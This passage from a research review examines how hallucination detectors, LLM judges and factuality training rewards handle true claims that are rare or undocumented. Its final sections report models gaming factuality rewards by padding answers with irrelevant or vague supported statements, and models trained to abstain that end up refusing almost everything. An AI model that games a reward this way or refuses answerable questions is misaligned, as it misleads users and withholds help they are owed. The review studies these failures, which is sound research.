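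They also tested directly whether true additions were causing the rejections. They took 140 answers that both annotators had judged correct and had another model delete everything except the core answer from each. Two deletions went wrong, leaving 138 pairs. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini rejected 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Additions were thus a major cause of the false rejections, but not the only one.

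Older automatic methods made different errors. ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference. With cutoffs tuned to the human labels, it rejected only 13% of correct answers but accepted 49% of hallucinated ones. Those cutoffs were between 0.03 and 0.10. Several papers that test hallucination detectors use 0.3 or 0.5, and a higher cutoff can only reject more answers, including correct ones. BERTScore, which compares texts by numerical representations of their words, rejected about 30% of correct answers and accepted about 30% of hallucinated ones.

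Valjakka and colleagues also tried an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. At its standard cutoff, it rejected 94% of the correct answers, probably because many references are only a few words long and a full sentence rarely follows from a reference like "Melbourne" alone.

These results come from short reference answers and small models, and 29% of the answers were cut off by a length limit. More importantly, the true additions weren't especially surprising. In the examples Valjakka and colleagues print, models added that *The Catcher in the Rye* came out in 1951 or that Jimmy Carter was the 39th president. The experiment shows that a faithfulness rule rejects ordinary truths that the reference omits, but not whether it rejects surprising ones more often.

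Unexpected true details might fare worse under the factual-correctness prompt. The judges had no search tool, so they had to use their own knowledge to decide whether an added detail was false. A judge can easily accept the publication date of a famous novel but may reject a true detail that conflicts with what it learned in training.

### Do people overlook support that is there?

People can also mistakenly reject a statement that the reference document does support. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes in 14 fact-checking datasets, in which each item pairs a statement with a document and a label. They filtered out statements too vague or subjective to check and kept 1,749 items, about half of them labeled supported and the rest unsupported.

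Four language models judged every item. If at least one model's verdict differed from the label and its reasoning passed three automated reviews, two of the researchers examined the item. They examined 344 items and found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all items), 159 ambiguous items (9.1%) and 68 mistakes by the models. The ambiguous items became GrayFacts, and the rest of the collection, with the wrong labels corrected, became ClearFacts.

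The totals show which way most of the corrections ran. The number of items labeled supported rose from 876 to 897, even though Seo and colleagues were also removing ambiguous items. Corrections toward "supported" must therefore have outnumbered corrections toward "unsupported" by at least 21:

*corrections toward "supported" = (117 + 21 + ambiguous items removed from the "supported" group) / 2*

That gives a minimum of 69 out of 117, or 59%, and the number is higher if any of the ambiguous items was originally labeled "supported". In AggreFact-CNN, which covers news summaries, the number of unsupported items fell from 47 to 21, and at most 12 of those 26 items were removed for ambiguity. In SciFact, which checks scientific claims against research abstracts, there were few corrections, and slightly more of them changed "supported" to "unsupported" than the reverse.

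The original annotators therefore seem to have missed support more often than they saw support that wasn't there. But Seo and colleagues checked only items where a model disagreed with the label. If the models tended to find support, most of the labels checked would have been "unsupported". The researchers also read a model's reasoning before deciding, which may have influenced them.

Many of the ambiguous items depended on what the reader was expected to know. In one, the document called a football club United and the statement called it the Red Devils, a nickname of Manchester United. Only a reader who knew the nickname would see that the document supported the statement. Two strong models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts. FActScore's assumption that no one would dispute whether a statement is supported is evidently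 wrong for a fair number of real statements.

### Undocumented claims and claims that contradict the documents

Suppose a chemistry handbook gives a compound's melting point as 80 °C and doesn't mention whether the compound dissolves in alcohol. Support-based and contradiction-based checks would both accept the claim that it melts at 80 °C and reject the claim that it melts at 95 °C. Only the contradiction-based check would accept the claim that the compound dissolves in alcohol, and it would also accept the claim that the compound doesn't.

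Suppose a careful new measurement shows that 95 °C is right. The claim still fails both checks, because the handbook contradicts it. A contradiction-based check can pass a true claim that nobody has written down, but it fails a correct finding that contradicts the literature.

A claim that reports a new finding may fail even after the finding is published. VeriScore defines a claim as inconclusive if some search results support it and others contradict it, and it counts inconclusive claims as unsupported. As long as the old value keeps appearing in the results alongside the new one, a claim stating either value could fail.

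The main argument for requiring support is that documents seldom contradict invented details. Min and colleagues sorted 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search. In 13 cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In another 7, annotators judged the claim from the whole page, often because it didn't mention something it should have. For example, a response listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's notable films, but neither her page nor the film's mentioned the other. A check for explicit contradictions alone would have accepted this claim.

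This reasoning works when the source would probably have mentioned the fact. It is reasonable for a notable film role but much weaker for another claim in the same group, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, because he could easily have done so without Wikipedia mentioning it.

Valjakka and colleagues explicitly exempt summaries and answers based on supplied documents from their criticism, because faithfulness to those documents is often the right standard. If a model summarizing a patient's record adds a true fact about a drug, a doctor may wrongly assume that the record mentions it. Valjakka and colleagues therefore advise benchmark builders to say which standard they intend and to test any automatic judge against a small set of human labels that follow that standard.

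## How do hallucination detectors score a true answer that the model rarely gives?

Hallucination detectors score an answer using the model's own behavior, so gaps in an answer key or a document don't affect the score. But a correct answer that the model rarely gives can show the same signs as an invented one. Semantic entropy gives the rare correct answer the same score as every other answer to the question, SelfCheckGPT treats it as a likely hallucination, and a probe's score depends on its training examples.

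### Semantic entropy

To compute semantic entropy, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ask a model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. As they explain in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a second language model then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If *p* is the share of the samples in a group, then, summing over the groups:

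*semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p*

The score is 0 when all ten answers match and 2.30 when all ten differ. A fuller version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its words, but the simple count works about as well.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C, a mutant protein, and sometimes answers KRAS G12D, a different mutant. They state that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

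The grouping step can also cause a false rejection. In one example, a model correctly answered that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service on 1 October 1998. Some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The grouping program treated these as different meanings, so the entropy was high and the method flagged a correct, unsurprising answer.

### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence of a model's response by comparing it with 20 more responses the model gives to the same prompt. In one version of the method, a language model checks whether each of the 20 supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and an unclear answer as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. A score near 1 marks a likely hallucination.

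SelfCheckGPT looks for support for a statement in the model's other responses instead of in documents, so a true detail loses points if those responses leave it out, even if none contradicts it. Manakul and colleagues reason that a statement found in no other sample is probably invented. That was a reasonable assumption for their test material, 1,908 sentences from biographies written by GPT-3, because annotators judged only 27% of the sentences accurate.

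### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question ten times, giving G12D nine times and the correct G12C once. The entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.33. For SelfCheckGPT, we can compare each answer with the other nine. None of the others supports G12C, so the G12C answer scores 1. Eight of the other nine support each G12D answer, so it scores 1/9, or 0.11.

| Ten samples | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT: each wrong answer | SelfCheckGPT: each correct answer |
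|---|---|---|---|
| Nine share a wrong answer, one is correct | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Five share a wrong answer, five are correct | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Nine are wrong in different ways, one is correct | 2.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both methods require choosing a cutoff score above which an answer counts as a hallucination. With a cutoff of 0.5 for both, semantic entropy accepts both answers in the nine-to-one case, while SelfCheckGPT accepts the common error and flags the correct answer. When the samples split evenly, both methods flag both answers.

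Semantic entropy does not flag the lone correct answer because it assigns one score to each question rather than to each answer. This helps little in practice, because a system that shows users the model's most likely answer would show them G12D, which is wrong, with the same reassuring score.

These calculations don't take into account that G12C is correct. If nine samples had contained G12C and one G12D, the entropy would still be 0.33, and SelfCheckGPT would still give the lone answer a score of 1, this time rightly because G12D is wrong. Semantic entropy measures how much the samples disagree, and SelfCheckGPT measures how rare an answer is among them. Disagreement and rarity both tend to accompany error, which is why the methods work as often as they do.

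### How often is the rare answer right?

The nine-to-one case is extreme, but a correct answer is fairly often in the minority. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 responses per question from each of three models on 150 questions. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, at least one of the 16 responses was correct in 43% of those cases, or about 9% of all cases. Distrusting rare answers is usually sensible because the most common answer is right far more often, but it counts against the correct answer when the model's usual answer is wrong.

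Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared otherwise identical models with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Errors therefore look more like the first row of the table and less like the third, which makes agreement weaker evidence of truth. But reasoning also shrank the set of problems on which varied answers could affect the outcome by a factor of 2.7, so the detectors' mistake should occur less often.

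Repeated runs of a model can agree for reasons that have little to do with an answer's content. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, got the same wrong letter in every repeated run. When the options were shuffled, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content in only 35% of cases. A correct option could therefore look rare partly because of its position in the list.

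### Probes and their training labels

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, train probes to judge names, dates, citations and similar details as the model writes them. At each word or piece of a word, the model's state at one layer is a long list of numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies these by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1:

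*probability of hallucination = σ(w·h + b)*

The function σ does the conversion. Setting the probe's weights requires many labeled examples. Obeso and colleagues got them from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for each detail and labeled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They counted details with either of the last two labels as hallucinations, including any true detail that no web page confirms. The finished probe doesn't consult documents, but it was trained on labels that depended on whether a search found support.

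They also tested the labels. In one test, they paraphrased Wikipedia passages and inserted errors. The labeling program caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the details they had left alone. In another, a person checked 50 details from the models' own responses and agreed with the program on 84%. If four-fifths of the details in a text are true, then at the error rates from the Wikipedia test, about 44% of the "hallucinated" labels would be on true details. The program would probably do worse on true details that are harder to look up than facts from Wikipedia.

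Random label errors mostly make a probe less accurate, but a consistent error is worse because the probe can learn it. If the labeling program tends to reject obscure truths, the probe may learn to flag whatever internal activity goes with obscurity. A developer who used the probe's score as a training reward could then pass this bias on to the model. Nobody has shown that this happened with the probes of Obeso and colleagues, but their main tests on long responses couldn't easily reveal it because the same program labeled the test data.

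*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy, rather than truth labels, from the model's internal activity, so errors in an answer key can't affect the training. A trained probe can also score an answer without drawing ten samples. But even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would give the nine-to-one case the same low score that semantic entropy does.

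How a probe trained on truth labels would score G12C depends on whether the model's internal activity while writing G12C resembles its activity in the training examples labeled as hallucinations. We can't tell this from the ten samples. Such a probe could in principle flag the nine common errors and pass the rare correct answer, or do the opposite.

### What a detector's accuracy score can hide

Most of these studies report AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained on the model's internal activity. The order was reversed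 on long responses by Llama-3.3-70B, where the basic probe of Obeso and colleagues scored 0.87 and an adapted version of semantic entropy scored 0.71.

AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so it doesn't show how many correct answers a detector would reject in use. It can also be high even when the detector fails completely on a small group of answers. Suppose 5 of every 100 correct answers are surprising, and a detector scores those five below every wrong answer and the other 95 above every wrong answer. Its AUROC would be 0.95, but any cutoff strict enough to reject even one wrong answer would also reject all five surprising correct answers.

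The labels used in these tests are a further problem. Valjakka and colleagues point out that most detectors never see an answer key, but researchers use one to decide which answers were correct when scoring the detectors. For short answers, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each answer meant the same as the expected one. A true answer missing from the key would count as an error, and a detector that flagged it would get a better AUROC.

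Some studies suggest how often detectors distrust correct answers. *HalluScan* (2026) sorted 600 responses into eight equal groups by a detector's confidence in them. In the least trusted group, 73% were hallucinations, so about a quarter were not. In the most trusted group, 36% were hallucinations. Much of the difference came from the subject, since 93% of responses on science were hallucinations but only 2.5% of those on common sense. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, compared detectors on 17 models and found that those relying on the probability of individual words flagged too much. Such detectors are likely to flag a true but unusual name, because the model gives it a low probability.

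*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that models give some hallucinations with high confidence and some correct answers with low confidence. It attributes the confident hallucinations to false knowledge inside the model and recommends correcting that knowledge or supplying documents. It offers no comparable remedy for the correct answers given with low confidence.

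### Errors that the model repeats

Researchers have looked much more closely at the other half of the nine-to-one case, in which a common error passes the detector. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. As models in two families grew larger, other errors became much less frequent, but self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly.

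Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones. This can happen because self-consistent errors, by definition, barely vary between samples, while the model's correct answers sometimes do.

Probes did better on self-consistent errors, scoring between 0.75 and 0.86 when Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same dataset. Adding a second probe that read another model's internal activity raised the range to between 0.81 and 0.93. Two models seldom make the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model might also recognize a true answer that the first rarely gives, but only if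 the second has learned it.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with wrong answers that a model kept giving however they worded the question, even when they told it that it could say "I don't know". Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 50.4% of these answers on average, though the rate varied widely between methods. Of the kinds of uncertainty signal in the study, the model's internal activity revealed the most of these errors.

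These results make probes the most promising family of detectors for the nine-to-one case, since they can sometimes detect an error that the model repeats. But a probe that detects the common error may also reject the rare correct answer. For example, a probe that flagged all ten answers would catch all nine errors but also reject the correct one.

### Scientist QA

Scientist QA shows how a model can learn the facts needed to answer a question and still usually get it wrong. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built the test's 2,925 questions for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each question describes a person in terms that fit two similar scientists, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. In their example, the person is a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and the choices are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still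 pick Einstein because it associates him so strongly with relativity.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, got 23.9% of the main questions wrong. In 61% of those errors, it correctly answered both questions about the deciding facts when they were asked separately. If such a model occasionally gives the right answer to the main question, that answer may not be a lucky guess, but a detector based on agreement would still treat it as suspect.

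Hu and colleagues then ran several detectors on answers by the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists these results alongside those for TriviaQA, a collection of ordinary trivia questions, and adds a new detector. The table gives AUROC on the full set of questions.

| Detectors | TriviaQA | Scientist QA |
|---|---|---|
| Three based on uncertainty, including semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT | 0.71–0.75 | 0.53–0.58 |
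| Three based on internal activity | 0.73–0.87 | 0.57–0.66 |
| Keyword removal | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The uncertainty methods did little better than chance on Scientist QA because the model was often confidently wrong. A program that compared each answer with full profiles of both scientists scored 0.987. Hu and colleagues warn against comparing this score directly with the others, since only that program had the evidence. The profiles also contained the deciding fact. With incomplete profiles, the program could fail like any other check against documents.

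Keyword removal tests why the model prefers an answer, which the other detectors don't do. In one question, the description of a musician mentions Warner Bros. Records, which fits both Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, and then says that the musician was not associated with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model still chose Clapton. The detector removes the phrase that most influenced the choice and measures how the model's preference changes. If a misleading association caused the error, the model often prefers the correct answer once the phrase is gone. If the original answer was correct, removing the phrase usually leaves the model with no clear preference.

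The AUROC rises to 0.91 on questions where Tong and colleagues had confirmed that the model knew the facts. The method could therefore help identify a true answer that the model has learned but seldom gives. It is less suited to cases where the model has learned something false, for which they recommend outside evidence. The main version also needs a rival answer to compare with the model's choice. Scientist QA supplies one, but on an open question the unexpected true answer may not be among the candidates.

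### Detectors on unfamiliar data

A surprising answer is likely to differ from the examples that a probe learned from, so it matters whether probes work on new material. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that several did not. They tuned or trained five detectors on RAGTruth, a set of responses based on supplied documents and data. For Llama-2-7B, the detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.80 on RAGTruth, but between 0.48 and 0.55, which is about chance, on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset.

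Part of the explanation is that RAGTruth mixes three tasks, and models hallucinate much more often when turning structured data into text than when summarizing or answering questions. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that labeled every response to the data-to-text task a hallucination and every other response sound. The rule ignored what the responses said, yet it scored 0.71, close to the leading method's 0.73 to 0.75. A detector that had learned only to recognize the task would therefore score well on this dataset, but it would reject true answers in the data-to-text task because errors are common there.

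Other probes have transferred better. Obeso and colleagues trained theirs to detect invented names and dates, and found that they also picked out wrong answers in mathematics. Tan and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, where they scored between 0.69 and 0.79 on self-consistent errors. Both datasets consisted of short factual questions, so the change was smaller than moving from RAGTruth to SQuAD. Transfer seems to depend on how a probe's training data was built and how much the new material differs from it, so a good result on familiar questions is weak evidence that a probe will judge surprising answers correctly.

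### No separate figure for surprising truths

None of these studies reports how often a detector rejects surprising true answers. The usual test design makes such answers scarce. Farquhar et al. and Tan et al. both judge accuracy on the model's most likely answer, or a close approximation to it, so they would rarely score a correct answer that appears once in ten samples.

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) sets a mathematical limit on how often its detector rejects correct material. But the limit doesn't cover rare correct answers, because the paper treats a question as correctly answered only if at least 18 of 20 samples resemble the reference answer. If only 1 of the 20 is right, the question counts as one that causes hallucinations, and flagging it counts as a success.

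The closest measurement comes from research on choosing between answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives separate results for questions on which most AI agents in a group were wrong and a minority was right. Majority voting, which can also serve as a training reward, necessarily scores zero on these questions. A method that examined the agents' reasoning chose the correct minority answer 65% of the time on one set of mathematics problems and 82% on another. When the majority was right, the method chose correctly 97% and 92% of the time. The method could therefore recover many rare correct answers without rejecting many common ones, at least in mathematics, where a program can check the reasoning step by step.

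## What do models learn when factuality scores become the reward?

When developers use a factuality score as a training reward, the model learns to leave out claims that the checker would reject and, if the reward permits it, to say "I don't know". On short questions, most of the answers the model stops giving are wrong, though a few are correct. In long answers, nobody has measured how many of the missing claims were true. What the model learns depends heavily on the reward's design, and two recent designs treat true but undocumented claims in opposite ways.

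### Learning from ranked answers

The first methods used preference training. FactTune (Tian et al., 2023) scored a model's own answers with FActScore and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. FLAME (2024) did this only for requests that call for facts, and ranked answers to other requests by how well they followed instructions.

Suppose two answers to the same question each make ten claims, all true. The reference documents support nine claims in the first answer and seven in the second. FActScore ranks the first answer higher, and training on that ranking makes the model less likely to give the second, even though neither contains an error.

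When Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained FLAME for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, its biographies scored higher on FActScore than the original paper reported. But a judge model preferred its answers to those of a conventionally trained model only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several ways of choosing fine-tuning examples, including FLAME's. Models trained using the methods with higher FActScores tended to refuse more often, especially when asked for biographies of obscure people, and their answers contained fewer supported claims in total.

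A newer method changes the preference labels. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label each answer in a preference dataset as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer was hallucinated and the other factual, they swapped the two. This helps when people preferred a confident "Sydney" to a plain "Canberra" as the capital of Australia. But if GPT-4o-mini mislabeled a surprising but correct answer as hallucinated, the swap could reverse a correct preference. The reversed pair would also get extra weight in training, because the method gives more weight to pairs whose labels differ.

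Despite that risk, the method produced no visible preference for popular misconceptions. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where many correct answers contradict common beliefs.

### A reward for supported claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a reinforcement learning reward at Meta from VeriScore, the claim checker that uses web search. If *F* is the number of supported claims in an answer and *T* the number of all claims, then:

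*reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)*

The first term of the reward is close to the share of claims that the search results support. The second rewards detail. The third depends on whether a language model judges the answer to be better than one from a reference model. The main version gave the second term a weight (λ) of 0 and the third a weight (μ) of 0.1, so it had no separate bonus for detail.

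An answer with ten claims, nine of them supported, has a first term of 9/11, or 0.82. Adding another supported claim raises this to 10/12, or 0.83. Adding a true claim that the search results don't support lowers it to 9/12, or 0.75, a loss four and a half times as large as the gain from the supported claim.

We can work out when an extra claim is worth making. If the checker will judge it supported with probability *p*, the expected first term becomes (*F* + *p*) / (*T* + 2). This is higher than before only if:

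*p > F / (T + 1)*

In the example, the claim needs a better than 82% chance of being judged supported to be worth including. Being true helps only if it raises that chance. Suppose the model is certain of a fact, but the search results confirm only 60% of facts of that kind. On this term alone, the model should leave that fact out, but it should include a claim that is only 85% likely to be true if the search results would certainly confirm it when true.

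The threshold equals the answer's current score, so it rises as the model improves. Based on the average claim counts that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report, it would be about 0.50 for the original model and 0.71 for the trained one. Adding a true but undocumented claim therefore lowers the score more when the model is doing better.

The other two terms help only a little. Setting λ to 0.1 would lower the threshold in the example from 0.82 to 0.73. The comparison with the reference answer could justify including a claim that has no chance of support, but with μ at 0.1, the claim would have to raise the answer's chance of winning by 68 percentage points, which a single extra fact will rarely do.

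Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way and tested it on six benchmarks. The average share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, while unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.8. A judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 54.4% of the time. The study had no human checks, so it doesn't show how many of the unsupported claims that training removed were true.

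Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore by having two of their team label the same 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was wrong on 3% of the claims it had accepted and 35% of those it had rejected. The researchers counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence didn't settle it, so the 35% doesn't include any rejected claims that were true but undocumented.

The choice of reference documents also affects which claims earn a reward. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for methods that gave long answers. The article passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web search results had supported. A model trained with Wikipedia as its reference could learn to drop many claims that would have earned a reward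 if checked against web search results.

### A reward for avoiding contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced a contradiction-based reward called binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. A program retrieves eight passages related to the answer, and a language model checks the whole answer against them for contradictions. The reward is 0 if it finds one and 1 otherwise. The model's instructions explicitly allow information that the passages don't contain, and "I don't know" also earns a 1.

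The table shows how one extra claim changes each reward, assuming that the checkers make no mistakes and that nothing else in the answer contradicts the documents.

| Extra claim | First term of the Meta reward, starting at 0.82 | Binary RAR, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the documents support it | 0.83 | 1 |
| True, but the documents don't mention it | 0.75 | 1 |
| True, but the documents contradict it | 0.75 | 0 |
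| False, but the documents don't mention it | 0.75 | 1 |
| False, and the documents contradict it | 0.75 | 0 |

Like any check that looks only for contradictions, Binary RAR passes claims the documents don't mention, whether they are true or invented. It penalizes a true claim that contradicts the documents much more than the Meta reward does. An answer with 20 true statements could lose its entire reward because one of them conflicts with an outdated web page. Training samples eight answers per question, and if the other seven pass, the rejected answer gets a large negative advantage, which makes all 20 statements less likely.

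To collect documents, the researchers took real conversations with OpenAI's models and used the existing response to each question as a search query. They discarded questions with fewer than three matching documents. The training questions therefore concern fairly well-documented subjects, and the evidence was likely to match an answer that a chatbot had already given. A very different answer might conflict with the documents, or it might avoid contradiction because they don't discuss it.

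Training also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a strength of β. In the ideal case, maximizing the reward minus this penalty gives:

*new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)*

Qwen3-8B was trained with β at 0.001. At that setting, a contradicted answer would practically vanish, and the remaining answers would keep their relative proportions. Suppose a model answers the earlier question about the drug sotorasib with the wrong G12D 90% of the time, the correct G12C 9% of the time and "I don't know" 1% of the time. If the documents contradict only G12D, the ideal result is G12C 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time. Binary RAR can thus make a rare correct answer the most common one. But if outdated documents contradicted only G12C, the correct answer would practically vanish.

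This calculation applies to questions used in training. On a new question, the model has no verdict from the checker and must rely on general signs that an answer may be wrong, such as its own uncertainty. But the model can also be uncertain about an answer that is correct but rare.

### Fewer claims, but about as many supported ones

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared Binary RAR with a VeriScore reward on Qwen3-8B. For long answers, the hallucination rate in the table is the share of claims that the documents don't support.

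| Measure | Original model | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers, PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers, GPQA | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| Accuracy when forced to answer, PopQA | 20.2% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| Accuracy when forced to answer, GPQA | 48.2% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

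With Binary RAR, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that the model learned to leave out statements it was uncertain about.

That is a reasonable reading, but the evaluation can't show whether the filter also removed undocumented truths. The reward penalized only contradictions, but the evaluation counted any unsupported claim as a hallucination, so removing an undocumented truth would have counted as an improvement. On average, each biography lost about 16 unsupported claims. If a tenth of those were true, each biography lost about 1.6 true statements, and the published figures would be the same.

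Other researchers have found smaller benefits. *Only Say What You Know* trained four models with each reward and scored them with the version of VeriScore that combines precision and recall. On Qwen3-8B, the average across five benchmarks was 65.6 before training, 65.2 with a VeriScore reward and 65.8 with Binary RAR. Llama-3.1-8B improved much more, from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward.

Amatya and colleagues trained one model with each of five factuality methods, including the Meta reward, and found almost no significant improvement over the original model. They gave the Meta reward run only a tenth of the published amount of training, so the result is weak evidence about the method at full scale. But it suggests that the gains depend heavily on the training setup.

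### Does the model forget the answers it withholds?

PopQA asks short questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. After training with Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of them, got 26.8% wrong and got 18.0% right. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told the same model to give its best guess, it got 20.6% right. The difference of 2.6 percentage points suggests that the model would have correctly answered roughly one in 20 of the questions it declined. The estimate is rough because the two tests used different instructions.

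Accuracy under forced answering didn't fall, so the model could still produce those answers but had learned not to give them. For most users this is a good trade, since we estimate from the published figures that training removed about 18 wrong PopQA answers for every correct one. But the lost correct answers were presumably among the model's lowest-confidence ones, and the study doesn't show whether they included the rare correct answers that hallucination detectors also flag.

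On GPQA, the trained model abstained on 27.5% of questions. By the same calculation, it would have gotten about 17% of those right if forced to answer. Random guessing among four options would get 25% right, so luck could account for all of those correct answers. PopQA has no answer options, so a correct answer there is more likely to reflect knowledge rather than luck.

Binary RAR gives a correct answer and an abstention the same reward, so only the penalty for moving away from the original model stops the trained model from abstaining on everything. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives +2 for an answer that matches the answer key, +1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, answering earns more than abstaining only if the chance of a match is above two-thirds. If the key is likely to contain a popular mistake, the expected reward is therefore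 higher for abstaining than for giving the true answer. KnowRL training can also be unstable. Some of the runs by Amatya and colleagues ended with the model refusing almost everything, including every run that skipped an initial round of fine-tuning.

A refusal withholds more information when the question calls for a long answer. *Only Say What You Know* tested a method that trains models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's average score from 65.6 to 30.2. The paper's own method withholds individual claims instead. It labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, depending on how many of the step's claims VeriScore finds support for, and trains the model to build its answer from the reliable steps. This raised the score to 70.6. It also shortened the answers by 63%, but the reasoning by only 12%. A model trained this way could reach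 a correct but undocumented claim in its reasoning and then leave it out of the answer.

### Irrelevant, vague, short and copied answers

A model can also raise its factuality score without becoming more accurate. In an early experiment with the Meta reward, someone asked who Leon Wildes is. The model answered that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and gave a long list of facts about immigration law. Almost every claim was supported, but few were about Wildes.

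Chen, Kulikov and colleagues then trained the model with different combinations of the reward's terms. The figures are averages over their six benchmarks.

| Terms in the reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
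| Support and comparison (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward that produced the highest share of supported claims also produced the least popular answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but not very relevant. Comparing each answer with a reference answer largely fixed this but slightly lowered the share of supported claims.

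Vague statements have a similar advantage. "She had a long career in film" is easier to support than the name of her third director, so it more easily passes the threshold derived above. Chen, Asai and colleagues observed this when they trained a model with a VeriScore reward. Its answers became more superficial, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2. This tendency would work against unexpected answers even if the documents contained no mistakes, because surprising facts are usually specific.

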